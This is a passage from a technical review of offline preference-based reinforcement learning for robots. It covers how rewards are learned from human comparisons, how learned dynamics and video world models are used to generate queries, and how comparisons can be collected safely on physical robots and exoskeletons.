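A constant reward has the same effect when all recordings continue for the same length of time from a given state, because R then equals V(s). If some recordings end early, the constant reveals part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for this reason. The one-legged hopper's recordings end when it falls over, so a positive constant rewards it for staying upright, which probably explains why the constant did better than zero there.

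To decide which datasets can test a reward, Shin and colleagues calculated

(true − best substitute) / (true − worst substitute)

where the substitutes are the constant reward, the zero reward and the random policy. In the small maze this is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87%, so a robot with an uninformative reward loses most of what it could have gained. The hopper in the table scores 0%. They kept the five datasets that reached about 20%, which are the five tasks in the earlier table. A workshop version of the same work, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, set the threshold at 25%, which would exclude HalfCheetah on the later figures. The kitchen is also a doubtful test, because the true reward and the zero reward both scored 0.3 there after rounding. The clearest tests are therefore the two mazes and Flow Merge, and disagreement lost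 on one of these.

A dataset can generally test a learned reward if the recordings contain random behaviour or many different tasks, so that copying all of them wouldn't accomplish any particular task, but not if they come from an expert at the task. The algorithm can also matter. On recordings of HalfCheetah gathered while it was still learning, a constant reward lowered the score by 5% with advantage-weighted regression and by 80% with conservative Q-learning. It is safest to train a second policy on the same data with the same algorithm but every reward set to zero, and to credit the learned reward only with the improvement over that policy.

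### Changing the reward model

Later researchers mostly kept the outline of OPRL and tried to learn more from each human comparison. The usual reward model scores each step on its own and adds up the scores, but people may judge a step by what came before it. Putting toast on a plate is worth less if the robot has just picked the toast up off the floor. Preference Transformer, published by Kim and colleagues in 2023, uses a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, to let each step's score depend on earlier steps.

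Kim and colleagues also released sets of comparisons for simulated tasks, some answered by experts and some by a program. Many later researchers have reused these sets, which contain at most 500 comparisons according to *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) abandons the Bradley-Terry model because that model can fit individual mistakes too closely. Its method, SARA, trains a network to represent what the preferred segments have in common and how they differ from the rejected ones. The reward at each step is the similarity between the robot's behaviour and the preferred set. SARA doesn't need pairs, so a person could just pick out some good recordings.

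Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on simulated control tasks with answers from people and programs. When 20% of the answers were wrong, SARA's policies scored 31% higher on average than those from the comparison methods. That error rate is realistic, since they cite a study in which human labellers disagreed with each other 25% of the time. However, a similarity score can't separate what people liked about the preferred segments from what those segments happened to share.

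### Asking only about behaviour that matters

OPRL requests comparisons of segments whose reward is uncertain, even if no sensible policy would visit them. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two lead to a dead end, and their rewards could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The other two have a known reward of zero and lead to states from which the robot can earn high rewards. The reward models' predictions differ most for the first two actions, but comparing them wastes a question because the best policy would choose neither.

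OPRIDE therefore measures disagreement about value, meaning the total reward that the robot can expect from a state onwards. It trains two reward models and runs offline reinforcement learning on each to get two value functions, V₁ and V₂. It then asks about the trajectories A and B for which

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

is largest. Suppose the first function gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, while the second gives them 4 and 6. The result is |4 − (−3)| = 7. The two functions disagree strongly about which trajectory is better and by how much, so the answer will contradict at least one of them. If both trajectories were worth 4 more under the first function than under the second, the result would be zero, since the functions would agree about the comparison.

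The method also uses pessimism, lowering the estimated value of behaviour that the models are uncertain about. It reduces the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most, so later rewards count for much less. This stops the policy from pursuing a large reward that exists only because of an error in the reward model.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 over ten Meta-World tasks. OPRL averaged 30.4 and Preference Transformer 31.4, so Preference Transformer's more flexible reward model hardly helped with so few answers. In a separate test on seven tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the pessimism and changed only how the program chose its queries. My simple averages of their scores are 58 for random queries, 57 for queries chosen by disagreement about the reward, and 83 for queries chosen by disagreement about value.

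 The choice of queries clearly mattered here, though not in the way that OPRL had assumed.

The older method, OPRL, did worse with a reward learned from ten answers than a policy trained on zero rewards. On a task called sweep, the zero-reward policy scored 29, OPRL 7 and OPRIDE 79. On push, the zero-reward policy scored 58, OPRL 11 and OPRIDE 59. The zero-reward score on push is puzzling because Yang and colleagues elsewhere report a score of 1 for behaviour cloning on the same task, and training on zeros should give much the same result.

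The robot tasks were all simulated, and a scripted labeller answered the queries. For five Atari games, fifteen people with gaming experience each answered 50 queries per game, and OPRIDE also did best there. Its performance depends on its settings. On a bin-picking task, it scored 93 when it penalised 30% of the steps and 71 when it penalised 10%. Researchers with a simulator can test both policies and keep the better one, but a team without a simulator would have to run real rollouts to find the right setting.

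### Learning from the recordings before asking anything

Recordings show how the robot and its surroundings move, which doesn't depend on what people want the robot to do. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore start without comparisons, training a network to predict which states the robot will visit after an action, and how often, under many different policies. The value of an action is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by the reward in the state visited, so the network doesn't have to relearn movement for each new reward.

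The network turns each state s into a list of numbers B(s), and describes a task by another list, z, of a few hundred numbers at most. The reward in a state is the weighted sum z · B(s). If B_A and B_B are the averages of B(s) over segments A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z · (B_A − B_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features, except that the network learned the features from recordings instead of an engineer picking them. With the features fixed, the loss has no local minima worse than the global one, so finding the best z is easy. A second stage adjusts the features and the policy to suit the task.

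The researchers avoided D4RL because wrong rewards can still score well on it, and mostly used recordings of simulated robots exploring without a goal. With 2,000 scripted answers, the method averaged 763 on four tasks for a two-legged walker, while OPRL averaged 254. On a four-legged robot, cutting the answers to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. The researchers also used existing sets of human answers for three simulated manipulation datasets. The method beat the best alternative on one, roughly matched it on another and did slightly worse on the third.

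The method still failed where the recordings had poor coverage. A simulated point robot learned to reach the top left corner of its arena, scoring 927, but scored 6 for the bottom right corner, which rarely appeared in the recordings.

### Copying ten answers onto thousands of pairs

Luu and colleagues use the recordings to extend people's answers to segments that nobody has compared. A network pretrained on videos of everyday human activities turns each segment into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking behaviour gets similar lists. The program then uses optimal transport to match new segments to the ones that people have compared. Optimal transport finds the way to match two groups that gives the smallest total difference when every member has to be used equally.

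Suppose a person preferred segment W to segment L, and the program has two new segments, X and Y. Each segment has a weight of 0.5 to share out. If X resembles W and Y resembles L, the match might be 0.4 between W and X, 0.4 between L and Y, and 0.1 for each of the other two combinations. The evidence that X is better than Y is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

out of a possible 0.25, or 60%. With more answers, the program adds up the evidence from all of them. It keeps the copied answer only if the evidence is strong enough, and trains an ordinary reward model on the real and copied answers together.

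In simulation, Luu and colleagues started with ten answers per task, most of them from a script, and considered 10,000 or 50,000 new pairs. The copied answers were correct more than 90% of the time on six of the seven tasks checked. On the seventh, sweeping an object into a hole, they were correct 67% of the time. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded on four robot-arm tasks.

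| Task | Zero reward | Ten answers only | Ten answers plus copies | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 60% | 37% | 84% | 79% |
| Open a drawer | 61% | 36% | 71% | 83% |
| Slide a plate | 38% | 15% | 58% | 56% |
| Sweep into a hole | 47% | 36% | 58% | 66% |

On all four tasks, a reward learned from ten answers alone did worse than zero reward. On the door task, it did slightly worse than the true reward with its sign reversed, which succeeded 39% of the time. Copying the answers raised the success rate well above that of the ten answers alone, but only 10 to 24 percentage points above that of zero reward. The results barely changed when four people without a robotics background replaced the scripted labeller.

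Luu and colleagues also tested the method on a physical seven-joint Sawyer arm. Someone steered the arm with a keyboard through 40 to 50 attempts per task, about half of which succeeded. A person then compared five pairs of clips for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. With copied answers, the arm lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of 10. With only the original answers, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at each task. The reward learned from only the original answers was also high for some failed attempts, and one policy trained on it grasped the banana and then let go without lifting it.

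Behaviour cloning succeeded in 2 attempts with the banana and 4 with the drawer, but it had copied the failed demonstrations as well as the successful ones. Cloning only the successes would have been a fairer comparison and would have required no reward model.

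## Can a learned model of the world replace the simulator?

With a learned dynamics model, people can compare behaviour that no robot has recorded. A program generates an imagined trajectory to show them by feeding each predicted state back into the model to predict the next. The robot can also use these predictions to plan. Both uses require the model to predict accurately whatever determines success, which for moving toast is mostly friction and contact.

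### Judging danger without visiting it

Imagined behaviour is most useful when nobody wants the robot to try the real thing. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed a method called ReQueST that asks about dangerous states before the robot has reached any. It fits a dynamics model to existing behaviour and then searches for four kinds of imagined trajectory:

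- ones on which a reward ensemble disagrees
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which reveal bad behaviour that the reward model scores as good
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- ones unlike anything the person has judged so far.

For each kind, the program looks for the trajectory that maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the dynamics model)

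A high λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a λ of zero allows impossible trajectories if they are informative.

In ReQueST, the user labelled every step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing pairs, and in the experiments a program supplied these labels. In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started near the goal and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started near the trap. Methods that used labels only for behaviour the point had actually performed learned nothing about the trap, and their policies failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state without visiting one in training, and its policy never entered the trap.

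Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that a λ of zero would be essential, and it was. The user only had to judge whether a position was inside the trap, so it didn't matter whether the point could have reached that position. In a car-racing game, however, fully realistic trajectories worked best. People can therefore sometimes use impossible trajectories to teach a reward about outcomes, but the robot still needs correct dynamics to act on that reward.

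ReQueST also needs initial data. Reddy and colleagues collected it with random actions, which can be dangerous, although one dynamics model can then serve many tasks. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had people explore carefully instead. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering a player around a simulated 3D arena with apples to collect and, in one version, a cliff edge to avoid. The researchers trained a dynamics model on the resulting 15,000 trajectories to predict camera images. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing 700 reward sketches, which are curves showing how good each moment of a clip generated by the model is, so this study did not use pairwise comparisons either.

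The final player chose its actions by model predictive control. It used the dynamics model to predict the results of 128 random plans, carried out the first half of the best one, and planned again. It ate two of the three apples on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the trajectories with these mistakes and repeated the process, the player was about as safe as before.

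People had sketched higher rewards for being closer to an apple, so the best policy under the learned reward alone would have been to walk up to one and stand there. The researchers therefore added a handwritten bonus for making the apple disappear.

The method also relies on danger being visible in advance, as it is when a player stands near a cliff edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor looks fine until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest collecting data with plastic cups, hoping the model's predictions will carry over to porcelain. They left tests on real robots to future work.

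### Comparing imagined clips

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people did answer pairwise queries about imagined behaviour. The task was again a car-racing game, which the researchers treated as the real world. They recorded 600 drives, fitted a dynamics model that generates images, and had a person drive in the model for about five minutes, deliberately including mistakes. A program cut pairs of clips from these imagined drives for the person to compare. A scripted labeller couldn't have compared them, because the game's reward applies to the game and not to images that a network generates.

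Driving in the learned model avoided the long waits of ReQueST's search, which took more than three minutes to produce one 50-step clip. At that rate, the 75 clips behind its best result would have kept a person waiting for four hours. For a robot arm with seven joints, though, someone would again have to operate awkward controls.

Answering 500 queries took about an hour, at seven seconds each. After 20 minutes of answering, comparisons led to much better driving than the same time spent on labels. But they did not clearly keep the car off the grass. The car got better at avoiding grass only when people also said which clips were unsafe and the program gave those answers more weight. Showing people imagined danger isn't enough if driving on grass counts in a comparison like any other reason to prefer the other clip.

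The dynamics model did not have to be very accurate. With only 25 recorded drives, the model could barely generate a bend in the road, yet the car still drove fairly well. With ten, the car could hardly drive at all. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the reward had captured a simple rule of staying on the grey and avoiding the green. When they changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the driving got much worse. A task such as handling toast would probably be harder to reduce to a rule about colours.

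### Planning and asking with the same predictions

The method of Liu and colleagues, called MoP-RL, doesn't need a separate search for queries because the planner has already generated plenty of trajectories. It plans with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw many random action sequences.
2. Predict the trajectory that each sequence leads to and add up its learned reward.
3. Keep the best few sequences, and draw new ones around their average.
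4. Repeat this several times, carry out the first action of the final average, and start again from the robot's new state.

Suppose the robot is choosing how fast to lower a slice of toast. The first draws might range from 0 to 10 centimetres per second. If the learned reward is highest at 2, 3 and 4, the next draws centre on 3 and vary less.

MoP-RL saves candidates from every round of this process, and people compare the pairs with the highest information gain. Early candidates vary widely, so people don't have to compare near-copies. The later ones show what scores highly under the current reward, so people can correct the reward before the robot acts on it much.

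Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel. PEBBLE has no dynamics model. It first lets the robot explore without a reward, then learns from comparisons of real behaviour, and rescores all its old experience whenever the reward model changes. Both methods received 60 answers in a simulated maze that gave them the robot's exact position. MoP-RL succeeded every time after 30 training rollouts. PEBBLE succeeded 81% of the time after 100 rollouts and every time after 200.

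However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 trajectories to fit its dynamics model, while PEBBLE had used 150 for its exploration. Neither of these depends on what a particular person wants, so a robot could reuse both. For n users, the totals are

MoP-RL: 1,000 + 30n

PEBBLE: 150 + 200n

MoP-RL and PEBBLE use the same number of trajectories for five users, and MoP-RL uses fewer for six or more. If PEBBLE had to explore afresh for each user, MoP-RL would use fewer for four or more.

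| Users | MoP-RL | PEBBLE, exploring once | PEBBLE, exploring for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 350 | 350 |
| 4 | 1,120 | 950 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 1,180 | 1,350 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 4,150 | 7,000 |

If each trajectory took 90 seconds including the reset, as in the earlier toast example, MoP-RL would need nearly 26 hours of robot time for the first user, compared with less than nine for PEBBLE. MoP-RL may also get ahead later than the sixth user, because Liu and colleagues didn't test PEBBLE between 100 and 200 rollouts, and about 150 may have been enough.

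On other tasks, MoP-RL needs more users before it saves data. In a simulation of a robot arm scratching a person's itch, MoP-RL used 2,500 trajectories to learn the dynamics and then eight training rollouts per user. PEBBLE used 150 trajectories in its first phase and then 100 rollouts per user. If both reused their first phase, MoP-RL would need fewer trajectories in total from the 26th user on. It also scored better on the task. These calculations assume that the dynamics stay the same for every user. In a kitchen, a new spatula or a different kind of bread might require new data.

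Demonstrations reduced the number of rollouts further. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to copy a few imperfect demonstrations and ran it in the learned dynamics with increasing amounts of random error. They assumed that trajectories with less error were better, and trained the reward model on these automatic comparisons before asking people for any. With two demonstrations, MoP-RL solved the maze after 18 training rollouts. It solved a version based on camera images 69% of the time with ten demonstrations and 25% of the time without any, while PEBBLE never solved that version.

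The labeller in all these experiments was a program that made no mistakes and skipped comparisons that were too close. MoP-RL also gathered much of its dynamics data by rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, which may lead a physical robot to break things. The careful human exploration used by Rahtz and colleagues would be safer, but takes more of people's time.

### Hopeful about rewards, cautious about dynamics

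If new rollouts are impossible, nobody can correct the dynamics model where it is wrong. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for this situation called Sim-OPRL. It is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about dynamics:

1. Fit several dynamics models to the offline dataset, and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever they disagree about what follows an action.
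2. Fit a reward ensemble to the answers so far. For each member, find the policy that would be best if that member were right.
3. Run these policies in the learned dynamics, and ask a person about the two imagined trajectories whose comparison most divides the ensemble.
4. Refit the rewards and repeat. At the end, train the final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both dynamics and rewards.

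The second step is optimistic because every trajectory that people see comes from a policy that might still turn out to be the best. If some members of the ensemble favour speed and others favour gentleness, a person might compare quick and gentle ways of serving toast, but not two ways of dropping it. The pessimism is a penalty that keeps the policies away from actions with unpredictable results, such as tossing the slice when no recording shows a toss. In a small artificial test, performance fell when Pace and colleagues left this penalty out of either the queries or the final policy.

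They also proved a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best possible one. For pairs of recorded trajectories, as in OPRL, the limit is

shortfall ≤ ε_T + 2ακ × C_R × √(L / N)

For imagined trajectories, it is

shortfall ≤ ε_T + 2κ × √(L / N)

The shortfall is at most the error due to the dynamics model, ε_T, plus an error due to the reward model, which shrinks as the number of answers N grows. L is larger when there are more possible rewards to tell apart or when we want to be surer of the result. κ is larger when some pairs are so one-sided that people's answers are almost certain, since we learn little from those answers about the size of the difference. α is at most 1 and accounts for the benefit of choosing recorded pairs by disagreement.

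C_R, the term that drops out, measures how poorly the recorded trajectories cover the comparisons that matter for the best policy. It can be very large because people judge whole trajectories, and the recordings may include every part of a good attempt at serving toast without any single attempt including them all. Sim-OPRL can use its learned model to combine those parts into one simulated trajectory and collect human comparisons of the result.

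Coverage still matters through the dynamics, because

ε_T = H × R_max × C_T × √(L_T / N_o)

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, R_max is the highest possible total reward, N_o is the number of recorded steps, and L_T is the equivalent of L for dynamics. C_T measures how poorly the recordings cover what the best policy would do. Halving ε_T takes roughly four times as many recordings of the same kind. If the recordings contain nothing like the best policy's behaviour, C_T has no upper limit and nothing is guaranteed, however many questions people answer.

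We can rearrange the second limit to see how many answers are enough to bring the shortfall down to a target ε:

N = 4κ²L / (ε − ε_T)²

Suppose the target is a shortfall of at most 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If the dynamics model accounts for 5 of those points, 15 are left for errors in the reward, and the number of answers needed, N, is proportional to 1/15². If the dynamics model accounts for 15 points, only 5 are left, and N is proportional to 1/5². The worse dynamics model therefore needs nine times as many answers, for example 450 instead of 50. If the dynamics model accounts for 20 points or more, no number of answers is enough.

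The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true reward and dynamics and that training finds the best fit. It also gives only upper limits on the number of queries, so a smaller limit doesn't guarantee fewer queries in practice. The experiments did agree with the proof, however. On HalfCheetah, with recordings of random behaviour, Sim-OPRL got within 20 points of the best policy after an average of 50 queries. Asking about recorded pairs took 71 queries when the program chose the pairs by disagreement and 108 when it chose them at random. A method that asked about rollouts in the actual environment took 36, partly because those rollouts also improved its dynamics model.

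The difference was greater in a simulation of treating patients with sepsis. Sim-OPRL took 225 queries, recorded pairs chosen by disagreement took 642, and real interaction took 75. Imagined trajectories made better questions than recorded ones in both tests, but an imperfect dynamics model still required people to answer more questions. Pace and colleagues did not test Sim-OPRL on a physical robot.

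### When people prefer the impossible

Pessimism can't help where all the dynamics models make the same mistake, because they don't disagree. Human comparisons may even reinforce the mistake. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which one imagined trajectory reaches the goal in seven steps and another reaches it in three by passing through a wall. A person asked which is better at the task may choose the shortcut, which further rewards the policy for relying on the error. Similarly, a person might prefer an imagined trajectory in which a spatula passes straight through the toast and lifts it perfectly.

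Their solution is to ask a different question, namely which trajectory is more realistic. They keep the Bradley-Terry model, but replace the total reward with the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to the trajectory:

P(person finds A more realistic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log p(A) − log p(B))))

Training on the answers then changes the dynamics model instead of the reward. Most people can give these answers without knowing how to operate a robot, since they can spot errors such as an object passing through a wall.

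Learning a dynamics model from comparisons takes a huge number of answers, because the model has to predict the whole next state, while a reward model only has to produce one number for each step. In simple puzzles and mazes, learning from scratch took about a million answers to match the accuracy of training on 1,000 observed transitions, even with a scripted labeller that made no mistakes. A robot that acts ten times per second produces 1,000 transitions in less than two minutes, while a million human answers at three seconds each would take more than 800 hours.

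Repairing an existing model is more practical. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained dynamics models for mazes on 500 transitions each, then used 1,600 answers to questions about places where an ensemble's predictions differed. In a 10-by-10 maze, this raised the share of correct predictions from 88% to 97%, compared with 93% when the questions were about random places. They say they are aiming only at obvious errors, and they haven't shown that people can correct subtle ones, such as toast that slides slightly too easily.

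### Video models of robots

Since 2025, the most ambitious learned dynamics models have been video world models. These networks, often pretrained on large collections of ordinary video, take a camera image and a robot's planned movements and generate a video of what should happen next. They could in principle show a person two ways of serving toast that no robot has tried, but researchers have mostly used them to estimate how often an existing policy would succeed.

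Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran one of the largest comparisons of a learned world model with reality, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted a video generator to a two-armed robot and ran eight policies in it, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials in total. The success rates in the videos ranked the policies in nearly the same order as the real trials did, but they were lower than the real rates.

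The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or hazards. For one policy, predicted and real success rates under four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The model's videos of the edited scenes also showed some unsafe behaviour, which the team then reproduced on the real robot. So a video model can already help find problems that would be risky to look for on a real robot.

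*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 540 evaluations. GPT-5, rather than people, judged the videos. The paper's video model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions for each session. DeepMind's test was harder because the policy had to respond to each new generated image, so an early error could change everything it did afterwards. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that in tasks with a lot of contact, small errors in such a loop can quickly lead to false events and inconsistent rankings.

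A high correlation can also be misleading. If three policies really succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the model predicts 20%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is 20 percentage points too low. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), the rankings are useful even though the success rates don't always match. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), notes that even the ranking depends on which policies researchers test. A model that ranks familiar policies correctly may misjudge one that reaches new states or exploits the model's errors, as policies trained on a learned reward tend to do.

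Preference queries compare individual attempts, so a correct average success rate is not enough. If five of ten real attempts succeed and the model predicts five successes, but in the wrong attempts, its success rate is exactly right but many of the comparisons will be wrong. Current models often make errors at the moment of contact. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model reproduced the arm's movements well but had trouble producing realistic interactions with objects.

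The same weakness appears in the WorldOracle benchmark, which gives video models the first image and the actions from real runs. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which the real arm failed to touch a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object it was handling. All seven models in the benchmark made this kind of error. O'Shei attributes these errors to training on demonstrations, in which an object nearly always moves with the gripper that closes on it.

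Better training can reduce this bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) had people label the outcomes of generated videos of three two-armed tasks, then compared these labels with the results in an ordinary simulator. Earlier models tended to show failed grasps as successes, especially for policies that rarely succeeded. The new model cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Because the comparison was with a simulator, it doesn't prove that the model matches reality.

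A false success affects the reward and the policy differently. If a person prefers the video in which the fruit leaves the table, their answer is right about the outcome, and a reward model that looks only at the resulting images will correctly learn to prefer that outcome. But a planner using the same video model will accept the careless grasp, because the model predicts that the fruit comes up anyway. If the reward model also takes the robot's actions as input, the person's answer directly teaches it that careless grasps are good.

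None of these video-model studies asked people which of two imagined robot behaviours they preferred and trained a reward on the answers. People judged success in the DeepMind and DreamTrue studies, and a language model or vision-language model did so in others. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), raters preferred the new model's videos 80% of the time, but they were judging video quality, not the robot's behaviour. The closest match is still the work of Kazantzidis and colleagues, who used a much simpler image model and a racing game. It is therefore still unknown whether people's comparisons of generated video can teach a physical robot a good reward.

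### Rebuilding the simulator

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Kyle Vedder favors traditional simulators. He expects robots to develop as language models have, first learning by imitation and then becoming reliable through reinforcement learning. He is highly confident that "the winning approach will be Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which engineers turn a real scene into an ordinary physics simulation, train the policy there by trial and error, and then move it to the real robot.

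If he is right, preference learning could return to the loop of 2017, in which trials are easy to run and people compare the results. A physics engine also has an advantage over a video model when a gripper misses, because it leaves the fruit on the table unless a simulated force lifts it. A video model trained on many successful grasps may show the fruit being lifted anyway.

Companies are already investing in the idea. In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs announced that it had acquired SceniX, whose software turns one physical task into many variations in simulation. The announcement gives no success rates, and the company has an obvious interest in the approach. The evidence from driving is stronger. In a September 2026 talk listed among KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger described street scenes rebuilt from recordings as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. Reinforcement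 learning in dangerous situations staged in these scenes reduced collisions by 45% and helped as much as 14 times more pretraining data.

A car, however, succeeds by not touching things. To serve toast, a robot has to touch nearly everything involved. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, writes the two kinds of transition as

simulated next state = f_sim(state, action, e)

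real next state = f_real(state, action)

where e stands for settings such as the mass of an object. Photographs of a kitchen can supply shapes and colours, but not these settings. Even with perfect settings, f_sim may be the wrong kind of function, for instance if it treats the bread as a rigid block.

Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, gives a similar example from factories, where cables bend differently every time. Lorica says that building a simulator that captures what determines success takes a lot of work. The Gemini team adds that making simulated images look real enough can take experts months.

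Vedder's approach therefore looks strongest for driving, walking and moving rigid objects, where existing physics engines already capture most of what matters. For soft or crumbling objects such as bread, a learned model has the advantage that nobody needs to write equations for how they behave. It can learn this from recordings, provided that they include failures, such as slices that slid, tore and fell. Without them, the model may well generate a successful outcome every time.

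## How can comparisons be gathered on a physical robot without harm?

A robot that learns from comparisons can do damage while it collects its first data, while it carries out the behaviour that people compare, and when it runs the final policy. An arm learning to serve toast could hit the tray during its first random movements, throw a slice across the room because a preference query includes a fast toss, or knock over a cup months later while running a policy that passed every test.

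| Behaviour that people compare | Collecting data | Carrying out the query | Running the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rollouts | Risk | Risk | Risk |
| Recordings | No new risk | No risk | Risk |
| Imagined trajectories | Risk, unless existing recordings are enough to fit the dynamics model | No risk | Risk |

People can judge dangerous behaviour from recordings or imagined trajectories while the robot stands still. Neither method makes the final policy safe, because the robot then acts on its own predictions in a real kitchen. If the arm never came near anybody's hand in the recordings, people's answers won't train it to slow down near one.

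*PreSa*, a method from *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), reduces this risk somewhat. People compare recorded segments and also label each one as safe or unsafe, and the program looks for a policy that fits the comparisons while meeting a separate safety constraint. The constraint is meant to prevent enough extra speed from making up for a little danger, as it can with a single reward. But the labels can only cover dangers that appear in the recordings, so a team still needs some protection on the robot itself.

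### When the person answering is inside the robot

A walking exoskeleton is a wearable robot that moves the user's legs. The user answers the queries and is also the one who could be hurt. A video can't replace a rollout because the user is judging how a gait feels.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used Wandercraft's Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints. Before anyone made a comparison, engineers had computed a library of gaits using a model of the exoskeleton and constraints designed to keep each gait stable. The learning program could only choose from this library, which provided much of the protection.

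Their method, CoSpar, keeps a running estimate of how much the user likes each gait and how uncertain that estimate is. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw at random one set of scores for the gaits that is plausible given the answers so far.
2. Have the user walk with the gait that scores highest in this set.
3. Ask whether they liked it more or less than the previous gait.
4. Let them suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step, and count the suggested gait as better than the one they just tried.

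The user seldom has to walk with a gait they almost certainly dislike, because such a gait rarely gets the highest score. Comparing each gait with the previous one also reduces the number of walks needed. Twenty walks give up to 19 comparisons, while 19 separate pairs would take 38 walks.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each then walked with the gaits that the model rated best, average and worst for them, without knowing which was which, and all three ranked them as predicted. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 216, although the best and worst gaits were probably fairly easy to tell apart. One of the three repeated the test with two parameters at a time, and the rankings again matched the predictions.

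CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait after each answer, which becomes too slow with more parameters. Six parameters with ten values each give a million possible gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes LineCoSpar, which draws a random line through the gait that currently looks best. It then updates its estimates only for the gaits on that line and those the user has already tried or suggested.

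The six parameters were step length (8 to 18 cm), step duration (0.85 to 1.15 seconds), step width (25 to 30 cm), maximum step height (6.5 to 7.5 cm), sideways pelvis tilt (5.5 to 9.5 degrees) and forward pelvis tilt (10.5 to 14.5 degrees). Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits, starting and stopping every walk themselves. They then compared the gait predicted to be their favourite with four random gaits. The predicted favourite won 20 of the 24 comparisons: all four for four people, three for another and only one for the last. Each session took about two hours, half of it setup.

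People seem to want different things, so a formula for comfort can't replace asking them. The energy that users burned was uninformative, because the exoskeleton does the walking for them. A measure of how closely the body's weight stays over the feet correctly predicted all of one person's preferences, but only 38% to 75% for each of the others.

The volunteers were all able-bodied, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. This matters for safety as well as comfort, because a person with little feeling in their legs may not notice that a gait is hurting them.

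Fatigue also limits how many comparisons a user can make. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), five people chose between two settings of a hip exoskeleton in each of 20 rounds, with a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking, so rest took up about a quarter of the session. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used only 12 comparisons per person.

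In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), users of an ankle exoskeleton rated 101 settings and compared 100 pairs of settings at each of three walking speeds. If someone preferred the setting they had rated lower, they repeated both judgements until the conflict disappeared. The resulting data are consistent, but they don't show how often people contradict themselves.

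### Learning what to avoid

CoSpar and LineCoSpar search for one good gait. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map a user's preferences over the whole range of gaits, which means trying some that the user dislikes. They therefore asked for a label after each walk, as well as an optional comparison with the previous one. The labels were "very bad", "bad", "neutral" and "good", where "very bad" meant that the user felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. A choice among four labels provides at most two bits of information.

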